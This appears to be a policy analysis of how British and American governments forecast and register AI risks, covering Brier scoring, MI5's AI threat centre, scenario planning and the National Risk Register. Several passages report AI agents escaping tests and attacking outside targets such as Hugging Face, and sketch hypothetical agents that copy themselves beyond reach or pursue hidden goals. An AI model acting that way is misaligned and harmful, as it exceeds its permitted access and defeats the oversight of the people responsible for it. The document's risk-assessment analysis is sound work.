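Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than that.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and says so, can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100 per cent, her expected score worsens to 0.30, and if she says 50 per cent, it worsens to 0.25. This matters in government, where an official may want to exaggerate to sound decisive in front of a minister, or hedge to avoid blame for a mistake.

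Even good forecasters need to answer many questions to show their skill. If unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will beat one who says 50 per cent by an average of 0.04 a question, but luck has a large effect on each result. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require about 165 questions. A site with 35 questions open at a time, each lasting three months, would need a little over a year.

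For short, well-defined questions, that is perfectly practical. Forecasters also learn from the results while they still remember why they gave their answers.

Scoring forecasters against outcomes is unreliable for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A forecaster who correctly says 1 per cent scores 0.0001 in every year without a disaster, while one who says it can never happen scores a perfect zero. There is about a 90 per cent chance that no disaster happens in ten years, in which case the second forecaster has the better record. A government that promoted people on their scores would then probably promote the one who had ignored the risk. Other scoring rules penalise "never" more heavily, but only after the disaster happens.

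Forecasts of distant events have a similar problem, because nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, when the government will already have spent the money that the forecast was meant to guide. Forecasters can partly reduce this problem by also answering shorter-term questions, such as when open-weight models will catch up with today's closed ones. Good scores on those questions would show that they understand the technology's progress, but would be much weaker evidence that they can judge how a hostile state will behave when it has such a model.

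Questions about AI are also usually related. If a chip shortage slowed progress, twenty forecasts about new models might all fail for that reason. A forecaster with a good record on those twenty questions may have made only one correct judgement, about the supply of chips.

### The cyber centre's two assessments

The NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied the yardstick to AI in public. In January 2024 it assessed how AI would affect the cyber threat over the following two years. In May 2025 it published a second assessment, covering the period to 2027. Its analysts combined secret intelligence with information from industry, academic research and open sources. Some of their main judgements were:

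| Published | Judgement | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Next two years | Almost certain (95% or more) |
| January 2024 | Easier access to AI for unskilled criminals will add to the ransomware threat | Next two years | Likely (55 to 75%) |
| May 2025 | AI will make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | To 2027 | Almost certain (95% or more) |
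| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences do not keep up | By 2027 | Realistic possibility (40 to just under 50%) |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks will happen from start to finish | Before 2027 | Unlikely (25 to 35%) |

The two "almost certain" judgements give a direction but no amount. The first would be correct whether attacks rose slightly or tenfold, though the two outcomes would require very different spending. Nobody could score that judgement precisely, because many victims never report an attack. The judgement on critical systems applies only if Britain's defences do not improve quickly enough, so it would be unfair to score it if they did.

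The last judgement is the most informative, because it could easily have turned out wrong. It may have done so in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without a person directing the attack. Whether that incident contradicts the judgement depends on what "advanced" means, and on whether the NCSC meant only attacks started by criminals or hostile states. A forecasting site would have needed to settle both points before anyone gave a probability.

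Even if the incident counts, the NCSC did not necessarily make a bad judgement, because it had allowed roughly a one in three chance of such an attack. A forecaster who had said 30 per cent would score 0.49 on this question, which is a poor score but an ordinary one for somebody who makes many forecasts.

The sixteen-month gap between the assessments may be a bigger problem than their wording. In that time, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow fourfold if it doubled every eight months, and more than tenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Departments that relied on the first assessment until the second appeared could have been planning for much weaker models than attackers already had.

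### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, set up the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in 2026, CNA reported. Its director general, Ken McCallum, announced the centre later that year in his annual speech on 13 October. The centre is part of MI5 and draws on experts from the institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

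McCallum said the centre would produce all-source assessments that "separate the bluster from the realities". The institute contributes knowledge of what the models can do, the National Crime Agency contributes knowledge of what criminals are buying and selling, and MI5 contributes secret intelligence on terrorists and foreign agents in Britain. MI6 and GCHQ are also working closely with the institute, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

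Biological weapons show why the government needs all this evidence in one place. McCallum said he would "attach greatest weight" to this form of misuse, though nobody had yet used AI in this way. In LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he described two dangers. If safeguards fail, AI could give dangerous knowledge to terrorists with little skill, many of whom have wanted such weapons for 25 years but have not found them easy to get. AI could also produce new pathogens.

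Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, Constantin reports. In her view, AI amplifies existing expertise, and attackers still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to deliver the weapon. If she is right, the government should watch a few capable laboratories closely, whereas safeguards on public models matter more if unskilled terrorists are the greater danger.

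The institute could study how much models help beginners in a laboratory, and MI5 could find out whether any terrorists are trying to recruit biologists or buy equipment. Apart from the institute's own team, none of the named contributors specialises in biology, so the centre would presumably also need help from the government's health and defence scientists.

McCallum also mentioned dangers from AI itself, including a system that can out-think people, and said MI5 was giving them serious attention. MI5's usual methods would help much less against these dangers, because there may be no human plotter to follow. The best early evidence would probably be in AI companies' records of what their AI agents do, so any assessment depends heavily on what the companies disclose. On the day of the speech, according to Constantin, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

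### One version of the truth

Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico Europe report that Constantin cites. Without the centre, departments might offer competing assessments, and a minister could choose the one that suits a policy already decided or put off the decision until the experts agree.

UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that the government, not the centre, will make the final decisions on how to respond. This division makes sense because an analyst who wants a particular law may be tempted to exaggerate the threat that would justify it. It also leaves ministers to weigh matters an intelligence assessment does not cover, such as the cost of a safeguard to British companies.

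Relying on a single view can make forecasts less accurate, as the Brier score shows (lower scores are better). Suppose one department gives an event a 50 per cent chance, another gives it 90 per cent, and the event happens. They score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, but the average of their forecasts, 70 per cent, would have scored 0.09. An averaged forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average, because their errors partly cancel out. The centre gains this benefit if it collects independent views and then combines them, but loses it if the contributors discuss the question first and settle on the view of the most senior person in the room.

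A minister should hear more than the 70 per cent figure. If the institute's experts think an attack is close to certain and the crime agency's think it is as likely as not, their reasons may matter more than the average. The institute may have tested a model that the crime agency has not heard of, or the crime agency may know that the gangs cannot yet get such a model. A single assessment can report that disagreement, and in this case it should.

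### A third centre, without the same history

AITAC is MI5's third assessment centre and follows a model MI5 has used for more than 20 years. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre opened in June 2003 at Thames House, MI5's headquarters, with staff from several agencies. Its director reports to the director general of MI5, and the centre advises government departments and the companies that run critical infrastructure. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team followed in 2017 to assess spying, sabotage and interference by foreign governments.

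The terrorism centre also sets the national threat level, a simple rating for the public and businesses. In April 2026 the level rose to "severe", meaning an attack within the next six months is highly likely, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*. If "highly likely" is used here as the yardstick defines it, the chance is 80 to 90 per cent. Ministers, police and businesses, rather than the centre, decide what extra protection to provide.

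It would be hard to give AI a similar threat level. A terrorist attack is a fairly well-defined event, while harm from AI could be a fraud, a hospital computer outage, an engineered disease or a model escaping its developer's control. A hospital manager would learn very little about what to do from a single level covering all of these. Separate levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be more useful, though analysts would have no past AI-enabled biological attack from which to estimate a probability.

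Analysts in the older centres can draw on long records. MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, so its analysts can compare a new plot with many earlier ones and study how often suspects with similar plans carried them out. The new centre has evidence of terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but AI models change so quickly that a case from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027.

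MI5 built the older centres to assess people with hostile intentions, and AITAC to assess a technology that all of those people can use. Both the terrorism centre and AITAC could therefore assess a terrorist who uses AI to plan a drone attack, and both the state threats team and AITAC could assess a foreign government's AI-assisted sabotage. Unless MI5 has decided which of them has the final say in such cases, ministers could still receive competing assessments from within MI5.

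Public accounts of AITAC don't explain how MI5 handles these overlaps or how the centre's papers relate to those of the JIC. They also give no budget, number of staff or exact opening date. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published assessment of what terrorists can't yet do with AI would help them decide what to learn next. MI5 could safely disclose more about its methods, including how many years ahead the centre looks and whether anyone later checks how many of its forecasts came true.

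## How does the UK government scan the horizon and put AI in its risk registers?

MI5's new centre assesses what people might do with AI. The government also has to prepare for developments that nobody is planning, such as a crash in AI investment or a sudden loss of office jobs. The Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, studies possible futures of this kind. The Cabinet Office keeps registers of the emergencies that departments must plan for.

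### Getting an early warning to the right person

Horizon scanners find early signs in research papers, patents and conversations with specialists. A single sign is usually too weak to support a probability estimate. Scanners have to decide which signs deserve a closer look, then tell someone who can act on them.

A review by Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, found in 2013 that UK government departments coordinated their horizon scanning poorly and that it had too little influence on policy. Day proposed stronger leadership from the centre, and the government agreed. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, began to chair a group that oversaw the work, with a small team in the Cabinet Office. That team later began working jointly with the Government Office for Science.

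Day's complaint about coordination applies equally to AI. The first sign of a new danger could appear in the institute's test transcripts, a hospital's computer logs or an embassy's report, so someone needs to see all three.

### Five stories about 2030

The Government Office for Science has put much of its AI work into scenarios, detailed stories about what the world might look like in 2030. It wrote the first set in a hurry in 2023, for the Bletchley Park summit. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how it wrote that first set.

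The staff began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed.

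The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores each story from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five factors:

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
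| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The staff warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become outdated, and some have. In "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 is only somewhat better than in the early 2020s. In 2023 the best models had limited abilities in planning, reasoning and mathematics. The 2026 report cites METR's finding that the software tasks models can complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes long in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even in the slowest of the new scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The slow adoption assumed in "AI Disappoints" may still happen, but its assumptions about the technology are out of date.

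The 2023 scenarios also assume that AI is safer when a few companies control it, though only the scores reveal this. Safety scores 4 or 5 in every scenario where a few companies control AI, and 1 or 2 in both scenarios where access is open. Yet the agents that attacked real targets in July 2026 ran on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents show that a company can lose control of what a closed model does. They don't prove that closed models are as dangerous as open ones in ordinary use, because the agents were being tested, often with filters switched off.

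Official views on catastrophe have changed too. In October 2023, according to TechRound, the office wrote that many experts considered a threat to humanity "a risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". In June 2026, its key findings included "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. The two statements are compatible, since unlikely events are still possible, but they would give a minister different impressions.

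Other parts of the 2023 work have held up better. The staff expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI for several years. They also expected general-purpose models to become hard to test across all their uses, and the institute has since found that they are. A companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, judged that up to 2025 AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. That was a reasonable description of those two years, but it would be a poor one of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

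### The 2026 scenarios

The office published its new set on 15 June 2026, after working on it with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It now treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without employers needing fewer workers.

In two of the stories, progress slows. "Slow Burn" has limited use of AI and a market correction in 2028. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete with models that are often free to download, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In two more stories, AI can do most of what a remote worker can. People stay in charge of most tasks in "Augmented Growth", but many lose their jobs in "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029, and systems with hidden goals gain control of critical services.

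In "Take-Off", a few developers control the best models and safety is still poor, which breaks the old pattern. But "Take-Off" may be too slow to serve as the extreme case. If models begin to train their successors unaided in 2027, as Sellitto of Anthropic thought possible, the 2029 date could move earlier, even if those models did not yet beat experts at everything else.

The Government Office for Science assumes no new British policies in any of its scenarios, so that departments can test their own against them. For example, a minister could use them to consider whether the institute's voluntary agreements with developers will still work in 2030. In "Slow Burn", they might. In "Open Frontier", the institute would need agreements with many more developers, and users could remove the safeguards from a model after testing. In "Take-Off", the United States controls access to the leading systems,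 so the institute could have very little to test if the US refused access. The minister might conclude that the institute needs staff who can test open models within days of release, and that the government needs a firmer understanding with the US government.

The minister would not learn how much to spend on either, because the office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that collecting data and calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent. But without probabilities, the five scenarios can look equally likely, and officials are unlikely to believe that they are. Forecasters could help by estimating the probability of particular events within the scenarios, such as a market correction in 2028.

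The government also published the first set late. The report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, when some of its evidence was about 18 months old.

### How officials write and score an acute risk

UK officials treat floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts as acute risks, meaning events with a beginning and an end that need an emergency response. They assess the most serious ones in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version.

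The department that deals with a subject day to day is responsible for its risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), that department assesses each risk using a standard method, and a panel of specialists with an independent chair reviews the result. The department works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of an event that a government plans for. The scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes because planning for them would use up the money for everything else.

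A cyberattack on a water company was one of the new entries in the National Risk Register in 2026. In the scenario, an attacker gets into the computers that run the company's machinery and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its systems, a large population loses water and sewage services, and recovery could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

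Officials then estimate how likely this scenario is to happen within a set period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the period as two years for malicious risks and five for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. An earlier edition of the register, in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the period. The water attack has a likelihood of between 5 and 25 per cent, which scores 4 out of 5.

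The impact score covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Officials rated the water attack 3, or "moderate", a level that can mean up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The attack's likelihood and impact scores determine its position on a grid of 25 squares.

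The impact score depends heavily on the scenario chosen. A general failure of water infrastructure scores 5 for impact, or "catastrophic", and shares a square with a pandemic caused by an unknown disease. The cyberattack scores lower, presumably because it affects only one company. If officials had imagined an attacker using AI against several companies at once, the impact score would probably have been higher.

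Because the two periods differ, equal likelihood scores do not mean equal danger. If the chance of an event is the same every year, p is its chance over the whole period, and T is the length of the period in years, then:

annual chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

| Likelihood score | Chance over the period | Annual chance, malicious risk (2 years) | Annual chance, other risks (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
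| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 0.04 to 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 0.5 to 2.5% | 0.2 to 1.0% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 2.5 to 13.4% | 1.0 to 5.6% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |

A cyberattack with a score of 4 is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year as a pandemic at the same point in the band. If officials used a five-year period for the water attack, its chance would be between 12 and 51 per cent, so it might well score 5.

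The bands are also wide, since each boundary is five times the one below. If better AI raised the chance of an attack from 6 to 24 per cent, the likelihood score would stay at 4, and a business comparing two editions of the register would see no change.

### What the 2026 register does with AI

Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the July edition, including cyberattacks on data centres, water and police systems; interference in democracy; and a general failure of digital systems like the worldwide outage of July 2024. The government linked the update partly to AI, which it said was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI gave criminals new ways to attack.

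In the guide to the register, AI is mainly something that makes other risks worse. The UK government points out that AI can automate cyberattacks, which speeds them up and lets less skilled people carry them out. It continues to monitor how AI affects each listed risk. Treating AI this way makes sense for emergency planning, because the government deliberately plans for consequences that many risks share. If a cyberattack cuts off people's water, for example, they need tankers and bottled water whether a criminal wrote the malicious software alone or with an AI model's help.

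It makes less sense for an AI system that acts without anyone's direction. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, did not promise to add any. He replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. The guide's account of what changed in July mentions no such scenario.

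Later that month, the institute caught its own agents attacking outside targets.

### AI as a slow-building risk

A chronic risk is a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. The 2023 register already listed AI as a chronic risk, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence: how is the government approaching regulation?*. In July 2025 the UK government published *Chronic risks analysis*, its first separate assessment of these risks. It covers 26 of them, from climate change to antimicrobial resistance, under seven themes.

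The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* was meant to be used with the register, so that planners could see how slow changes might alter future emergencies. Officials assess chronic risks with a different method, so AI is not plotted on the grid. Instead, the owners of acute risks must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks affect their own subjects whenever they update the register.

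That rule is sensible, and it gives every department a reason to think about AI, but it can hide a danger that the departments share. Suppose ten emergencies in the register each have a 10 per cent chance of happening within two years. If they are unrelated, the chance of three or more happening is about 7 per cent. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that a powerful attack model spreads widely. Each emergency has a 40 per cent chance of happening if it does, and a 2.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of each emergency is still 10 per cent, so its position on the grid stays the same. No single department would notice that the chance of three or more happening had risen to about 17 per cent.

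Calling AI a chronic risk also suggests a gradual process, like a rise in sea level. The best models do improve fairly steadily over a year, but users get the improvements in jumps, when a developer releases a model or a thief copies one. A hospital's defences could therefore go from adequate to out of date within days.

### The Central AI Risk Function

In the autumn of 2023, the science department under an earlier government set up the Central AI Risk Function, a single team of policy officials and AI experts, to look at AI risks together. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new institute would supply the function with up-to-date information on the most advanced AI. The function could then combine test results with the rest of the government's knowledge.

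The team's main task was to keep the government's AI Risk Register, a list of risks to national security, the economy and society. Saqib Bhatti, then a junior minister, told Parliament in February 2024 that the team assessed these risks, monitored them, and identified who in government should be responsible for each one. The department itself would handle measures that cut across several subjects. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* presented the team as part of an effort to make policy more consistent between regulators.

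The department promised to begin publishing the register in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. A new government took office that July. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new ministers would introduce the register, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, said only that they were considering how best to engage the public. No published version appears to exist. Ministers might have good reasons to withhold entries on weapons, but they could publish a list of the subjects covered and who is responsible for each without helping terrorists.

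The Central AI Risk Function also collects information from the government's own use of AI. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the function. A department might warn others this way when one of its AI tools fails in an unusual way.

In July 2026, however, the government abolished the science department. AI policy and relations with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Digital transformation went to the culture department, and other work went to the business department (Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*).

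The announcements do not appear to name the Central AI Risk Function. It probably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI policy, which would put it in the same department as the institute and the National Risk Register. But its register named officials across government as owners of particular risks, and some of them may have changed departments too. If nobody has updated those names, a warning could go to someone who is no longer responsible for that risk.

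### Trying to write an entry for loss of control

An official who wanted to put AI on the risk register's grid might begin with a scenario in which an AI agent working inside a company copies itself to outside computers. The agent disrupts several online services and keeps running for weeks because nobody can find every copy.

The official would first need to choose a period over which to assess the risk. No person intended the harm, so under the register's rules it might count as a non-malicious risk and be assessed over five years, like a flood. But the government uses two years for attacks because they change quickly, and AI changes at least as quickly. If the length of cyber task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in two years and nearly 7,000-fold in five. The five-year figure isn't a credible forecast, and the difficulty of projecting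 AI progress that far ahead is an argument against a five-year period.

The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian article, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20 per cent. On the British scale, that would score 4 for likelihood. If officials also judged the impact to be catastrophic, AI would be in the same square of the risk matrix as the unknown pandemic. But the estimate is useful only if it is tied to an exact scenario, because "losing control" could include a few agents straying outside a test, which has already happened, or could mean that people can never regain control, for which the chance must be much lower.

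One scenario cannot represent both of these, and departments prepare for the scenario they are given. Before Covid-19, Britain's worst-case scenario for a pandemic assumed influenza. The Cabinet Office says it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The register already has separate entries for flooding from the sea, from rivers and from surface water. Officials could similarly write separate entries for an AI agent that escapes, a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and an engineered disease.

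The official would then need to find a department to own the entry. The Health Department would deal with an engineered disease and the Treasury with a banking failure, but neither has much influence over AI companies. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI policy, so it could own an entry on escaped agents. It also coordinates the whole register, so it would have to make sure that outsiders reviewed its own entry as strictly as everyone else's.

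The government has partly dealt with this problem for other emergencies. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, it said the Cabinet Office and lead departments had renewed the arrangements for managing each catastrophic risk. The Prime Minister had also set up a single committee of ministers in July 2024 to oversee long-term resilience. The same arrangements could cover a catastrophic AI risk, but officials would first have to put AI on the grid.

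### What the House of Lords wanted changed

A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Arbuthnot raised several of these problems in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), before ChatGPT was released. The committee criticised the government for assessing risks too secretively and over too short a period, and was concerned that officials gave too little attention to unlikely events that would do enormous damage. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer who could challenge departments' own accounts of how well prepared they were.

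In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government opted for a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and an annual statement to Parliament instead of creating that office. Jones gave the annual statement in July 2026, on the day he published the new register. The government also extended the period for assessing non-malicious risks from two years to five, and it now describes the register as "transparent by default".

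These changes did more to address the complaints about secrecy and short periods than the demand for an independent challenger. For AI, a longer period has both benefits and drawbacks, as the loss-of-control example shows. An independent risk officer might have been more useful, because they could have asked why the AI register remained unpublished and who would take it over when the science department closed.

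The Cabinet Office also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021 to review the method behind the classified assessment. The academy's report, *Building resilience*, recommended scenario-building techniques for exploring uncertainty and understanding the broad effects of a risk. The Government Office for Science already builds scenarios for AI, so officials could take events from its 2030 scenarios and score them for the register. One scenario, "Open Frontier", describes a world in which attackers outpace defenders. An official could turn it into an entry by choosing a target, a date and a level of damage.

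### Has anyone assessed the risk of superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. In autumn 2025, Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of superintelligence's potential impact on national security.

Baroness Lloyd, answering for the science department on 7 November 2025, did not give a yes or no answer. She acknowledged considerable debate and uncertainty about such systems, but said the government had to take the possibility of their development seriously. She said the institute's job was to gather evidence on emerging risks so that the government could understand their security implications.

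An assessment may have existed despite her answer, because ministers often decline to confirm classified work. But if she was offering the institute's research as a substitute for one, it was inadequate. The institute can test the models that companies have built, but someone else would still have to judge whether a hostile state might build a superintelligent system first, how Britain's allies would respond, and what the armed forces could do about it.

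Other ministers gave similar answers. When an MP asked in January 2026 what assessment the department had made of AI's risks and potential impact on society, Narayan pointed to the institute and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models' abilities much more than what society might do with them.

By June the government had described a future close to superintelligence, in "Take-Off". This was progress, because departments can now test their plans against it. The Government Office for Science didn't say how likely that future is and left out any government response, so "Take-Off" is still not a risk assessment.

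An MP had also asked in February how the science department defined loss of control, and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and listed research the government was funding, but he gave no definition. Without an agreed definition, one department could record the July incident, in which agents left the institute's test, as a loss of control, while another could record it as a near miss.

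## How do other countries divide the work?

Most governments have given AI work to departments they created for other purposes, but they have chosen different departments. They also differ in who tests models before release and on what authority, who assesses strategic risk, and how testing and risk assessment are linked. In Britain, the institute tests models by agreement with their developers, while intelligence analysts, scientific advisers and the officials who keep the risk registers assess longer-term risks.

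### A small American centre in a standards agency

The Biden administration founded the American institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a retreat from regulation, but the centre kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

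NIST's standards are mostly voluntary for companies, and so is CAISI's testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The British institute, with a much larger budget, had tested more than 30 models by that spring. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one model can go through several evaluations.

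CAISI can manage with few staff partly because it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who take part in evaluations and comment on them. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and from ten national laboratories. Some of those laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so their scientists have the expertise and clearance, which ordinary software testers lack, to judge whether a model's instructions for a bomb would work. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

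However, Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, and its leaders change often. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job four days after starting it in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

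### The National Security Agency's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. It directs several departments to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's parent department is only consulted. The classified measurements cover only cyber ability, so testing for biological danger still depends on CAISI and its taskforce.

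Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". Had the order applied to Anthropic's Mythos, the government's 30 days would have come before the model went to its first 50 or so organisations. By the day of the order, Anthropic was expanding access to about 200 organisations, and the public still had none. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the shorter period was a compromise with officials who opposed regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

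The order rules out any compulsory licence. But the government controls exports, and in the summer of 2026 it used that power to take Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the American scheme is voluntary in a different sense from the British one, since Britain has never threatened to stop a release.

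The administration completed the detailed framework in early August but did not disclose its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. It still had not published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release, but objects that developers and the public cannot see the rules. She points out that export controls on encryption used published key lengths, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to it even though the government kept its assessment methods secret.

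Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of the secrecy. The columnist argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the test tasks but a weak one for hiding the threshold. The one drawback of publishing the threshold is that a developer could aim to finish just below it.

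OpenAI wants to go further and make CAISI testing compulsory for the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI may have a business motive as well as a real concern for safety, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and the rule might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

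### The White House takes over

The centre changed its name again in the autumn, after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Its position in government changed too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

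Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that closeness to the President would increase the centre's funding of $10 million a year (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

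Both could happen. Outsiders would find it hard to test the critics' fear, because if the White House softened a finding, they would have no published original to compare it with.

The United States has long relied on the National Intelligence Council for strategic assessment. The council writes all-source estimates for the President, and every four years it also used to publish *Global Trends*, which looked up to two decades ahead. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the group that wrote *Global Trends*.

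Her successor, Jay Clayton, now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that is supposed to consider AI as a whole. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. At its first meeting, the force asked the President's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

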